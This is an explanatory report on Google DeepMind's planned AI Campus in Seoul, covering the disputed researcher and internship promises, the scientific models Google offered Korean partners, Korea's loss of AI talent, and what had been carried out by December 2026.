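The Singapore team works mainly on Google's own technology. Its tasks include improving Gemini, making AI work better in the region's many languages and cultures, and applying the newest models in Google's products and for its cloud customers. In a press release, Google DeepMind also promised to work directly with governments, businesses, civil society and universities across Asia and the Pacific, so collaboration with outsiders is not unique to the Seoul plan. The difference is that Google is supposed to set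 up a place in Seoul for its collaborators to use, whereas those in Singapore are partners of a laboratory staffed by Google DeepMind.

| | London AI Campus | Singapore laboratory | AI Campus in Seoul, as planned in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teaching teenagers about AI | Improving Gemini and adapting AI to the region | Joint scientific research using Google's models |
| Main users | 32 students at first, later others from Camden | Google DeepMind's own employees | Korean academics and research institutes, and startups according to the ministry |
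| Google's people there | Mentors from Google and Google DeepMind | Permanent research and engineering staff | Google's AI experts, in numbers still to be settled |
| Outside partners | Camden Council and Camden Learning | Governments, companies, civil society and universities in the region | The science ministry, universities and public research centres |

### In what sense Seoul is first

Reuters reported the claim that Seoul will have the first campus of its kind in the world. Whether that is true depends on what "its kind" means, since Google has had an AI Campus in London since 2024 and its AI researchers already work elsewhere abroad. The Asia Business Daily attributed a narrower claim to Kim, that the campus will be "the first outside the United Kingdom". This is accurate if it refers only to the name, but the distinction is modest because the London campus, the only earlier one, is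 a course for sixth-formers.

A better argument for Seoul is that, of the three sites, it is the only one Google planned mainly as a place for outside scientists to do research with the company's staff and models. If the campus works as described, Google could reasonably call it the first AI Campus for joint scientific research. It would be closer to the London model, though with older students, if it only gave Korean scientists training sessions and access to software.

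Google was preparing another AI site in 2026, which shows how freely it names such places. It named its King's Cross building Platform 37, partly after move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Se-dol, and planned a public space inside it called The AI Exchange. Google's *Platform 37 and The AI Exchange* describes the building as a hub for AI innovation and the public space as a way to deepen people's understanding of AI. Neither is a joint research centre like the one planned in Seoul, so they don't weaken the narrower claim.

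## The promise of ten researchers and the internships for Korean students

Kim Yong-beom told reporters on 27 April 2026 that Hassabis had agreed, at his meeting with the president, to send Google researchers to the AI Campus. Reports of the briefing differ on whether Hassabis promised at least ten or only said he would think about it.

### What Hassabis agreed to

Yi quotes Kim as saying that Hassabis "agreed to actively consider" sending Google researchers, and immediately afterwards that he "instantly accepted our request to send at least 10". In their article, which also reports Kim's words, Kim and Jin report only that South Korea asked for at least ten people and Hassabis said he would consider it. Google DeepMind did not mention the request in its post that day.

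| Account | Hassabis's answer | Who would come |
|---|---|---|
| Yi, 27 April | Would actively consider it, and instantly accepted at least ten | Google researchers |
| The Asia Business Daily, 27 April | Google was actively considering it, and immediately agreed to at least ten | Researchers |
| Lee, on the 27 April meeting | Would actively consider it, and agreed on the spot to at least ten | Google's research team |
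| Kim and Jin, 27 April | Would consider at least ten | Engineers from Google's US headquarters |
| The Asia Business Daily, 28 April | Responded positively to a request for ten | Google DeepMind employees, stationed at the campus |
| Google DeepMind, 27 April | No mention | No mention |

MLex carries the official Korean text of Kim's briefing for subscribers. Lee Sung Jun's article reads like an English translation of that text, but it mistakenly says that Hassabis asked for the ten people. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, so a translator probably supplied the wrong one. "Instantly", "immediately" and "on the spot" also look like translations of the same Korean phrase. Kim almost certainly said that Hassabis had accepted, and Reuters left it out.

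Hassabis's meaning is harder to establish. His reported yes to a request for at least ten researchers may have been a promise of ten, or an agreement to look into ten rather than two or three. The second reading fits Kim's two sentences better, because Hassabis would have had little left to "actively consider" if he had already made a firm promise. Kim also had an obvious reason to present the answer as favourably as he could.

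Later accounts are more cautious. The Asia Business Daily quoted Kim on the immediate agreement, but a day later wrote that Hassabis had "responded positively" and that the company was considering the move. Financial News quoted a speaker at the signing ceremony, apparently Hassabis, as hoping for "active exchanges of people." The speaker also discussed how to build a working-level team but gave no number.

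Hassabis most likely agreed in principle to a number the Korean side had proposed, with the details still to be worked out. Some later coverage made the agreement sound firmer. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026) said in its summary that Hassabis had accepted a request for at least ten engineers from the US headquarters. That summary combines the stronger answer in Yi's report with the American engineers in the Reuters report, where Hassabis had only said he would consider the request.

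### Who would come, and on what terms

The accounts also differ on who these people would be. A scientist who had worked on one of Google DeepMind's biology models could help lead a research project in Seoul, while an engineer would be more useful for getting Google's software to run well on a Korean laboratory's data. Of the three descriptions, Google DeepMind staff seems the most likely, because Hassabis ran Google DeepMind and could assign its employees himself. He would presumably have needed someone else's agreement to move engineers from other parts of Google.

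None of the accounts gives the researchers' seniority, fields, starting date or length of stay, or identifies who would pay. The English reports use the word "dispatching", which normally means that employees stay on their own company's payroll while they work elsewhere. If that is the meaning here, Google would pay the salaries, though the two sides could still split the costs of housing and research.

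It is also unclear whether "at least ten" means ten people at once or ten over several years. Google could say it had sent ten people if ten senior scientists lived in Seoul for two years, which would make a serious research group, or if ten engineers each came for a fortnight, which would amount to a series of workshops. Even ten at once would be fewer than one researcher for each of K-Moonshot's 12 missions, so Google would do better to concentrate them on one or two subjects.

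The ten researchers might not all work at the campus, since the ministry wants researcher exchanges to centre on the National AI for Science Center. An exchange could also mean a Korean scientist visiting London, which would add nobody to the staff in Seoul. Financial News wrote on 29 April that Google DeepMind's researchers would take part directly in K-Moonshot's large research projects, but they could do much of that by video.

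The offer was also rather personal to Hassabis, who gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory in August. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여* that Google was concentrating its core research staff on products such as Gemini and AI coding, and that a Nobel Prize-winning research team was moving to Gemini. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Korean biologists would probably most like to have the AlphaFold scientists in Seoul, but Google now has a stronger commercial reason to keep them elsewhere.

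### The internship offer

Google DeepMind did put the internships in writing, but without committing to take any interns. In its post, the company said it was "exploring internship opportunities for Korean students" as one way to connect Korean talent with the laboratory.

Hassabis spoke of internships "at our AI hub", and Kim Yong-beom listed hiring interns among the campus's activities. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry wants the internships to give talented Koreans first-hand experience of Google DeepMind's research environment.

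These statements most naturally suggest internships in Seoul, but they don't rule out London, where students would get an especially good view of Google DeepMind's research environment at its headquarters. The two sides also didn't say how many students Google would take, whether undergraduates could apply, or whether interns would be paid.

The internships depend partly on the ten researchers, since interns need someone to choose suitable problems and check their work. If ten resident researchers each supervised one or two students at a time, the campus could take perhaps 10 to 20. Without resident researchers, Google would have to supervise interns remotely or assign them to its other staff in Korea, and the interns would see much less of how the laboratory works.

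### What Google already offers students

Korean students can apply to Google DeepMind without a new agreement through Google's Student Researcher Program, which places students with research teams across the company. It is open to students enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree in computing or a related subject. They are paid to work on a research project hosted by a Google employee, typically at an office where the host's team has a place for them. Openings and locations change from year to year, and applicants compete with students from many other countries.

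Korean students who want an internship at Google DeepMind usually face distance as well as competition. Its main research offices are in Britain and North America, so an internship there may mean a visa, expensive housing and several months away from a laboratory at home. An internship in Seoul would remove most of these obstacles. Reserving places for students at Korean universities would be a bigger change, but Google hasn't said it will.

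Google has supported Korean students in other ways since 2015. By 2021 it had given awards to 11 doctoral students and helped 27 students present their work at international conferences, according to Google (2021). In 2020 it also began supporting workshops that encourage more women to pursue graduate study and research in computer science. These programmes mostly help students do research at their own universities. Eleven awards in about six years is a small number for a country with so many computer scientists.

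Google's training courses are much larger. Korea Times Canada's *Google Joins Hands with Korea* (2023) reported that Google planned to expand its Machine Learning Boot Camp in Korea from 200 participants to 500. More recently, the company provided 50,000 scholarships for AI Essentials, a basic skills course for job seekers. The course can help an office worker use AI, but it doesn't train anyone to design a new model for predicting the weather.

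Google announced the boot camp at an event it held with the science ministry in July 2023. It also said there that its research team would share results with a Korean body called the AI Innovation Hub and promote joint research. Resident researchers with interns working beside them would go well beyond that general offer, which may be why the Korean side asked for a specific number this time.

### Korea's loss of AI researchers

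Securing skilled people is one of the 12 strategic areas in the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan. Korea has strong universities, but it loses some of their best graduates to better-paid work abroad. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the country's net loss in 2024 at 0.36 AI specialists for every 10,000 LinkedIn members. This measure is imperfect because LinkedIn is less popular in Korea than in the United States, and Koreans who want to work abroad have more reason than others to join it.

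In a fuller estimate published in December 2025, the Bank of Korea found that about 11,000 Korean AI workers, or roughly 16% of the total, were employed abroad in 2024. In Korea, AI workers earned about 6% more than similar workers without AI skills, compared with about 25% more in the United States. With a gap that large, ambitious graduates can learn that California pays better without doing an internship.

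Besides pay, researchers may leave for difficult problems, powerful computers and capable colleagues, and the government can try to bring some of these to Seoul. Resident Google staff could pass on things that scientific papers tend to leave out, such as which experiments failed and how a team decides that a model is ready to use. A visiting lecturer can describe some of this, but people usually learn it by working together for months.

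The government has since applied the same idea to other companies. Choi Ki-chang (2026) reported in *李대통령, 방미 성과 9500억달러…빅테크 AI R&D 거점도 한국에* that during President Lee's visit to San Francisco in July, the government was trying to attract global companies' research centres to Korea. That week NVIDIA and KAIST announced a joint laboratory for AI agents at the university's graduate school of AI in Seoul. Students and professors are already on the premises there, whereas Google's campus will be on company property, where Google will presumably have more say over who gets in.

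### Whether internships would keep talent in Korea

Companies use internships to find future employees, and Google probably does too. In a briefing on its university work in Korea, Google (2023) said its aims included adding to its own research capacity and supporting the worldwide supply of computer science researchers. During an internship, the company has several months to judge a student, who also meets colleagues who can recommend them for a job. If most of the suitable jobs are in London or California, an internship in Seoul may just be a convenient first step towards leaving Korea.

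This worry is reasonable, but the students most likely to win a place could also find work abroad without it. Some would otherwise go to London or California for an internship. A place in Seoul lets them stay near their supervisors, and a joint project can give a Korean laboratory new methods and contacts that it keeps after the student leaves. Students who emigrate may still work with former colleagues or come back with more experience.

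In *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다* ("Talent gathers where research deepens"), Kim Kee-eung (2026), who heads Korea's national AI research hub, took a similar view of what attracts researchers. If he is right, the work available in Korea after an internship matters more than where the student interned. A few months at Google would do little to keep someone in Korea if they then had to choose between a badly equipped laboratory there and a good one abroad.

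On balance, the internships are probably good for Korea, provided they take place in Seoul and are part of projects with Korean institutions. They would barely change the total number of people leaving either way, since even 20 interns a year is very few compared with the 11,000 people already abroad. They could have a larger effect on a small field, where a handful of excellent researchers can make a big difference. The ministry could measure the effect fairly cheaply by asking Google to report how many interns it takes and checking where they are working two or three years later.

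## What the campus is to offer: scientific tools and Korean partners

Google DeepMind named five AI systems in its post of 27 April that it might use with Korean scientists. AlphaFold and AlphaGenome make predictions about proteins and DNA, and WeatherNext forecasts the weather. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs, and AI co-scientist suggests hypotheses for researchers to test. Korean laboratories can already use several of these online, so the campus has to offer more, such as help from Google's staff or access that others don't get.

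### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but working out the shape in a laboratory may take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order.

The user gives AlphaFold 2, the version that won Hassabis his Nobel Prize, a protein's amino acid sequence. The review *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* explains that the program compares this sequence with similar ones, mostly from other species, and with any known structures of related proteins. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to predict the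 position of each atom, along with an estimate of how accurate the prediction is. Google DeepMind has run the program on nearly all human proteins.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of AlphaFold that also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a likely structure. A common test is whether a program places a drug molecule within two ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position. By that measure, AlphaFold 3 was significantly more accurate than the traditional programs for fitting drugs to proteins, according to the review *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*.

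AlphaFold's main limit is that it predicts a fixed structure, while real proteins move. A drug that fits its target on a computer may also be toxic or never reach the right part of the body. AlphaFold can therefore speed up the early search for a drug, but it does little to shorten clinical trials, which take years. The K-Moonshot mission to develop drugs more than ten times faster would require shorter trials too.

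Google DeepMind says more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold. It doesn't explain the figure, which may include people who looked up only one structure. Even so, Korean scientists probably need a campus less for AlphaFold than for the other systems. Google's plan for AlphaFold is also vague. The company will "explore accelerating" predictions for proteins, DNA and RNA.

### AlphaGenome

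More than 98% of observed human genetic variation lies outside the parts of DNA that encode proteins. Some of these variants cause disease by changing when, where or how strongly a gene is active. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar variant in a patient often can't tell whether it is harmful.

AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long. From the sequence alone, it predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along that stretch in many kinds of human cell, such as how active each gene is, how tightly the cell packs the DNA, and where it cuts and rejoins the RNA copied from a gene. For human DNA, the model produces 5,930 sets of predicted measurements. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal and altered sequences. The difference between the two results is the mutation's predicted effect, which takes less than a second to calculate on one advanced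 GPU.

In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) tested the model on mutations found in patients with a form of leukaemia. The mutations were already known to switch on TAL1, a cancer-causing gene. For one of them, about 7,500 DNA letters from the gene, AlphaGenome correctly predicted the increase in TAL1 activity and the accompanying chemical changes around the DNA.

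Across 26 tests of predicting what mutations do, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model in 25. It lost to a specialised program, Pangolin, in a test on rare mutations that disrupt the cutting and rejoining of RNA. Avsec and colleagues also tested AlphaGenome on variants known to change gene activity, counting only predictions confident enough to be right about the direction of the change 90% of the time. AlphaGenome made such predictions for 41% of the variants, compared with 19% for the earlier model Borzoi, but that still leaves more than half without a confident prediction.

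The model has trouble with DNA switches more than 100,000 letters from the gene they control, and with differences between tissues. Its use in medicine is limited mainly because it predicts molecular effects, while disease also depends on development, environment and what the affected gene does. Its developers had not yet tested how well it makes predictions from individual people's whole genomes, which similar models are known to do poorly.

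Google DeepMind says in its post that AlphaGenome could improve the understanding of disease, but it suggests no particular Korean study. A sensible first study would check the model against measurements from Korean patients and volunteers. Some of the published tests used data from people of African and European ancestry, and a Korean hospital would want to know that the predictions are equally accurate for its patients.

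### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs by trial and error. The user gives it a description of the problem, a simple working program, and a second program that runs and scores each attempt. Google's language model Gemini then writes altered versions of the first program. AlphaEvolve keeps the versions that score best, and Gemini alters those in turn. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

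In a made-up example, a warehouse is packing parcels weighing 4, 7, 5, 3, 6 and 5 kg into as few crates as possible, with no more than 10 kg in each. The user's first program takes the parcels in the order given and opens a new crate whenever the next parcel doesn't fit in the current one. In the first round, one of the altered programs checks all the open crates for room. In the second, a new version also packs the heaviest parcels first.

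| Program | How it packs the parcels (kg) | Score: crates used |
|---|---|---|
| User's first program | 4 / 7 / 5+3 / 6 / 5 | 5 |
| Checks all open crates | 4+5 / 7+3 / 6 / 5 | 4 |
| Also packs the heaviest first | 7+3 / 6+4 / 5+5 | 3 |

The parcels weigh 30 kg altogether, so no program could use fewer than three crates. A real problem has far more possible solutions, and usually nobody knows the best score in advance. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that work differently from the highest-scoring one, so that it doesn't get stuck on one approach too early, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

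If the scorer in this example counted crates but didn't check their weight, the winning program would put everything into one overloaded crate. Writing a scorer that rules out such solutions takes knowledge of the subject, and some questions, such as whether a new drug will help patients, can't be scored by a computer in a few seconds. But a computer can check how well a program predicts the results of past laboratory tests, so AlphaEvolve could improve the software that chemists use to choose molecules.

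Google has used AlphaEvolve to make its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, and other researchers have used it to prove new results about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Its lead over other systems seems modest, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparison used Google's reported results instead of rerunning AlphaEvolve with equal computing power, so it doesn't show which system is better.

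The Asia Business Daily reported that Google intends to use AlphaEvolve in Korea to help find new drugs. Google DeepMind says in its post only that useful examples are emerging in drug discovery and energy. Energy might be the easier place to start, because a program that schedules power stations has an obvious score, the cost of meeting demand without a blackout.

### AI co-scientist

AI co-scientist, which Google now also calls Co-Scientist, helps researchers decide what to test. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language and adds any restrictions, such as which experiments the lab can run. Several AI agents, each Gemini with instructions for a particular job, then work on the problem together.

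One agent reads the scientific literature and proposes hypotheses. Another criticises them and searches the web for evidence that they are wrong or already known. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and rates them the way chess players are rated. A fourth combines or rewrites the stronger ones. Others group similar ideas and pass on lessons from earlier rounds. The scientist can add or reject ideas at any point.

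In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested the system on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They asked it to look for new uses among 2,300 approved drugs. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions to test on cancer cells in the laboratory. Three reduced the cells' ability to survive, and two had little or no effect.

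The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Specialists chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. In the most sensitive type of leukaemia cell, 10 nanomolar produced half the maximum effect, while the non-cancerous comparison cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to stop those cancers would have harmed the non-cancerous cells first. KIRA6 is worth pursuing for one form of the disease, but it is still far from being a treatment.

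In another test, the system took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, an important question in antibiotic resistance. Its top answer matched a discovery that a team in London had made but not yet published. This is impressive, but the team had chosen a question that it knew had a good answer, and most of the difficulty in research lies in not knowing whether a question has one.

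Experts also ranked the system's suggestions against those of three ordinary AI models on 11 biomedical problems, with 1 as the best rank and 4 as the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, so its advantage was small in this test. The comparison used models from around the start of 2025, and the system has probably improved along with Gemini since then.

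*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a suggestion good enough to test for a broader discovery. The warning applies to Co-Scientist. It can shorten the list of things to try, but its main limit is that people still have to do the experiments, and human experts helped choose the ones that produced its best results.

### WeatherNext

WeatherNext is a family of weather models from Google DeepMind and Google Research. They make ensemble forecasts, which are sets of slightly different forecasts from the same starting point. Small uncertainties in today's weather can grow into large ones within a week, so a single forecast can be badly wrong with no sign that it is. If 16 of 64 forecasts show a typhoon passing over Busan, a forecaster can put the chance at about 25%.

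*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how WeatherNext 2 makes its forecasts. The model takes two pictures of the world's atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses each prediction to make the next, reaching 15 days after 60 steps. At each step it uses a new set of random numbers to slightly alter the neural network, so every run follows a different but physically plausible course. One 15-day run takes just under a minute on a single Google AI chip.

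Getting the amount of variation right is the hard part. During training, the model makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for each place and time, and compares them with what happened, *y*. It tries to make this score as low as possible:

(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) / 2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2

The first part is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from each other. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, two forecasts of 22°C score 2, while forecasts of 18°C and 22°C score 0 because they lie on either side of it. If the temperature had been 24°C, the second pair would have scored 2. Over millions of cases, the model's average score is best when its forecasts vary about as much as the real weather does.

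Google's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, belongs to this family. Its developers trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its five-day forecasts had an average error of 230 km in a storm's position, compared with 370 km for ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European weather centre ECMWF. Forecasters would therefore get about 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy.

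In the 2026 season the model produced 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. Even with 50, it helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Typhoons are the same kind of storm as hurricanes, and the tests covered oceans around the world, so the results are likely to interest Korean forecasters too.

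The newest model, WeatherNext 3, came out on 3 September 2026. It uses satellite images to make a new forecast every hour, and can predict temperature on a grid of about 5 km. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, compared it with ECMWF's own AI ensemble over six weeks in July and August. In the first week of each forecast, WeatherNext 3's errors for conditions higher in the atmosphere were consistently smaller than the ensemble's, by about 10% on average, though six weeks is a short test.

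WeatherNext 3's main weakness for Korea may be heavy rain. Rasp and colleagues measured its accuracy only for rainfall up to 4 mm in six hours and left extreme rain for later work. A summer downpour in Seoul can bring many times that amount in one hour. They also found that the model's forecasts of a cyclone's strength and size were too similar to one another, which could lead a forecaster to underestimate the chance of an unusually severe storm. Google DeepMind proposed using WeatherNext in Korea to predict the effects of extreme weather, so a joint project would have to check how well it forecasts heavy rain and severe cyclones.

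The second proposed use, managing renewable energy on the electricity grid, looks more straightforward. WeatherNext 3 predicts wind speed 100 metres above the ground, about the height of a turbine, along with cloud cover and sunlight. A grid operator can compare these predictions with the actual output of wind and solar farms and find out within a few months whether the forecasts help.

### The first Korean partners

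Google DeepMind said it wanted to work first with Seoul National University, KAIST and the science ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs. It also offered to help with the ministry's AI Scientist Project.

The two universities are obvious choices because both have strong researchers in AI and the sciences. KAIST was already a partner and is developing an AI tutor with Google's cloud business, according to Google. The tutor is a teaching product, so it is only limited evidence of how well KAIST and Google would do scientific research together.

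The hubs could be at least as important. AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and AI co-scientist all produce predictions that someone must check with real cells or molecules. Google has the models, Korea has the biology laboratories, and the hubs are meant to bring AI into biology. Google DeepMind didn't say which model each hub would use or which diseases it would study. A project would go faster if the partners agreed early on who may see the data, especially patient data.

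For the AI Scientist Project, Google offered "joint research exploration and technical advisory" on how to integrate AI co-scientist. The ministry wants Korean institutes to build their own tools in the longer term, so Google would be advising on a programme meant eventually to produce a competitor to its own system. The arrangement can still suit both sides for some years, because Google would learn how a national research system uses its tool and the Korean developers would learn which parts are worth copying.

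AI co-scientist falls further short of the ministry's final goal of fully autonomous scientific discovery by 2035. Google built the system to work with a scientist, and experts guided all three of its main laboratory tests. A fully autonomous version would also need to run experiments, detect equipment failures, and decide when to give up on an idea. Advice on installing Google's software would cover only a small part of these requirements.

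### What "begin by exploring" commits Google to

Google DeepMind wrote that it "will begin by exploring collaborations" with the universities and hubs. Read literally, this commits the company to holding talks but not to reaching any agreements.

The wording elsewhere in the post is firmer, which suggests that the difference is deliberate. Google "will establish" the campus and "will collaborate" with the Korean AI Safety Institute. For the tools, it again promises to "explore" work with AlphaFold and WeatherNext, and it "looks forward" to joint research with AI co-scientist. None of these statements gives a university a budget, a starting date or a number of Google staff to plan around.

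British scientists got a clearer promise in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they would receive priority access to AlphaGenome, AlphaEvolve, WeatherNext and AI co-scientist. Google DeepMind's post on Korea offers access to its "most advanced AI for Science models" through the campus but doesn't mention priority. The difference wouldn't matter for a model that anyone can use online. But if Google could give only a few outside teams access to a new system, British scientists, unlike Korean ones, would have a written claim to go first.

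Cautious language is normal at this stage, and it would have been odd for Google to promise a particular study before its scientists had spoken to the Koreans who would run it. The exploratory stage ends when there is a named project with a research question and a person in charge on each side. Until then, Korean partners would be unwise to turn down other offers.

### What a physical site adds

Researchers can use most of Google's scientific tools without visiting the company. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* describes a study of DNA variants that affect RHD, the gene that makes people's blood Rh-positive. The research group ran AlphaGenome through Google's online notebook, using a version released for research in July 2025, and then checked predictions in the laboratory. A Korean team with internet access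 could have done the same.

WeatherNext is just as open. Google offers WeatherNext forecasts through its online data services (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). In August 2026, Google DeepMind also released the code and trained networks of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones for anyone to use and adapt. A small version can run in a free online notebook.

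Early access to new models would help Korean researchers, but probably not for long. Researchers could try AlphaGenome about six months before its paper appeared in *Nature*, so a Korean group with even earlier private access would have had a limited head start. In a competitive field, a few months may be enough to publish first. But early access alone wouldn't justify a campus, because Google could grant it remotely.

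Expert help looks more valuable, especially with AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how specialists using it spent many months working out what to ask for. They kept discovering restrictions they had forgotten to state or scores that rewarded the wrong thing, as in the overloaded crate example. Someone who has watched dozens of such attempts fail could save a newcomer a lot of time. This is easier in the same room, where a chemist can explain why a proposed molecule is absurd and an engineer can change the scorer that afternoon.

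How good the help is depends on who comes. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in June 2026 that John Jumper, who developed AlphaFold with Hassabis and others, had left Google for a competitor. But a Korean laboratory can use a model well without its inventor. An experienced engineer who stays for a year would often be more useful than a week's visit from a famous scientist.

Google doesn't offer any computing power in its post, although some of these tools need a lot. The average rating of AI co-scientist's hypotheses kept rising as the system ran longer, with no sign of levelling off. Those ratings came from the system's own tournament, so they are weak evidence of better science, but they suggest that a user with little computing power would get poorer results. A guaranteed allowance of computing power for each Korean project would be a simple and useful addition to the plan.

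Korea has also been seeking computing power from companies other than Google. NVIDIA announced in July 2026 that it would help expand Naver's data centre in Sejong to about 100,000 GPUs. That month, the science ministry also agreed to set up an AI research centre in Korea with the American chipmaker AMD (Nam, 2026, *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*). But even with more GPUs, Korea can't run the current versions of AlphaEvolve or AI co-scientist unless Google provides access to Gemini.

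The best reason for a physical site is research that neither side could do alone. For example, Korean forecasters could supply dense local weather records and test WeatherNext on summer storms while Google's engineers adjusted the model. Biologists at one of the hubs could measure the effects of a few hundred mutations and show the AlphaGenome team where the model's predictions fail. Such projects would improve the tools and give Google a reason to keep good people in Seoul after the publicity fades.

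### Reliance on a foreign company's models

*CodeEvolve* raises the concern that systems like AlphaEvolve usually depend on very large, closed models and a great deal of computing power. Outsiders can't inspect such a model or run their own copy, so the company could raise the price, change the model halfway through a laboratory's study or withdraw it. Other scientists might then be unable to repeat the work. The cybersecurity section of Korea's AI action plan reflects a similar worry.

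The risk differs a good deal between the five systems, because some have much better substitutes than others.

| System | Access without the campus | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Free website for non-commercial research | RoseTTAFold or ESMFold, which also predict protein structures |
| AlphaGenome | Online, through a model that Google hosts | Borzoi, or specialised models such as Pangolin |
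| AlphaEvolve | Only through Google | CodeEvolve and other open-source programs |
| AI co-scientist | Only through Google | Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse |
| WeatherNext | Forecasts online; WeatherNext 2 free to copy and run | ECMWF's AI ensemble |

WeatherNext 2 is the safest tool to rely on, because a Korean institute can keep its own copy whatever Google does later. It can't do the same with WeatherNext 3, which Google has offered as forecast data and as a service on its own cloud. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist are the riskiest, since both run on Gemini. But *CodeEvolve* showed in tests that an open program can get good results with language models anyone can download, and Gottweis and colleagues say their design for AI co-scientist would work with other models. A good enough Korean model could therefore replace Gemini in a similar system.

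Korean universities are also seeking partners besides Google. Song Dae-sung (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 서울대와 AI 기술센터 설립…피지컬 AI 인재 키운다* that Seoul National University is planning a technology centre with Nvidia, where researchers will use the company's open models to study AI for science, among other subjects. KAIST is also planning a joint laboratory with Nvidia. Nvidia is as foreign as Google, but a university is better off with two suppliers than with one, and it can keep open models if a partnership ends.

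The government's plan to use foreign tools while building its own is reasonable, provided it actually builds them. Refusing Google's tools until Korean ones are ready would leave Korean biologists and forecasters behind colleagues abroad who use them every day, a serious loss to accept for the sake of independence. In the meantime, laboratories can protect themselves by keeping their own data and scorers, recording which version of a model they used, and occasionally running the same problem on an open alternative.

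## From May to December 2026: what has been carried out

As of early December 2026, there is no known report that the AI Campus has opened. Google still has until 31 December to meet the deadline that Kim Yong-beom and the science ministry gave in April. Most of the other promises also remain unconfirmed.

| Promise or plan in April | What is known by early December |
|---|---|
| Open the campus within 2026 | No report of an opening |
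| Remodel the Startup Campus | No report that work has started or finished |
| Send at least ten researchers | No confirmed number, names or arrivals |
| Explore internships for Korean students | No report of places or applications |
| Explore research with universities and the AI Bio Innovation Hubs | No report of a signed project |
| Advise the ministry's AI Scientist Project | Talks in May on adopting two of Google's systems, with no known result |
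| Work with the Korean AI Safety Institute | No known joint publication |
| Hold working group meetings every quarter | No public account of a meeting |
| Open NAIS in May (the ministry's own plan) | Not confirmed |

Google most likely hasn't opened the campus at Autoway Tower, since an opening would probably draw a minister and television coverage, and none has been reported. Basement construction or the arrival of two engineers from London would attract much less attention, so either may have happened without an announcement. There is no sign that Google has cancelled the campus.

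### The campus, its staff and its students

It still looks possible to have the building ready on time. Google paused the Startup Campus on 13 March, which gave it almost nine months to redesign and refit the site by early December. That is normally enough for an office of about 2,000 square metres. A biology laboratory or a large computer room would take longer, but neither was part of the plan described in April.

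Quartz (2026) reported in April that the campus would be "up and running" before the end of the year. That would require more than an opening ceremony, because scientists would also need to have work to do there. Korean partners would lose little if Google opened in February with a team in place, and less than if it opened in December without one.

Google isn't known to have confirmed the ten researchers whom Hassabis discussed with the president. Arranging a visa, housing and perhaps a school for their children can easily take several months for anyone moving to Korea for a year. To have ten people settled in Seoul by the new year, Google would probably have had to choose most of them by September, just after it reorganised the laboratory they were likely to come from.

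Slow progress on the internships is easier to excuse, because Google DeepMind only said it was exploring them. Korean universities have long breaks in July and August and from late December to the end of February. The summer of 2026 came too soon after the announcement, and students would normally have applied in the autumn for internships this winter. The summer of 2027 is therefore the most realistic date for a first sizeable group, unless Google takes students through its existing worldwide programme.

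### Research projects and the ministry's own work

The most specific follow-up came on 20 May, when ZDNet Korea reported that the government was discussing the adoption of AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve. An agreement would give Korean laboratories access to two systems they can't download, but it would not necessarily involve joint research. A ministry could pay for accounts, as it does for other software, and Korean scientists would then be Google's customers. That might suit a biologist who needs hypotheses within a month better than joint research would.

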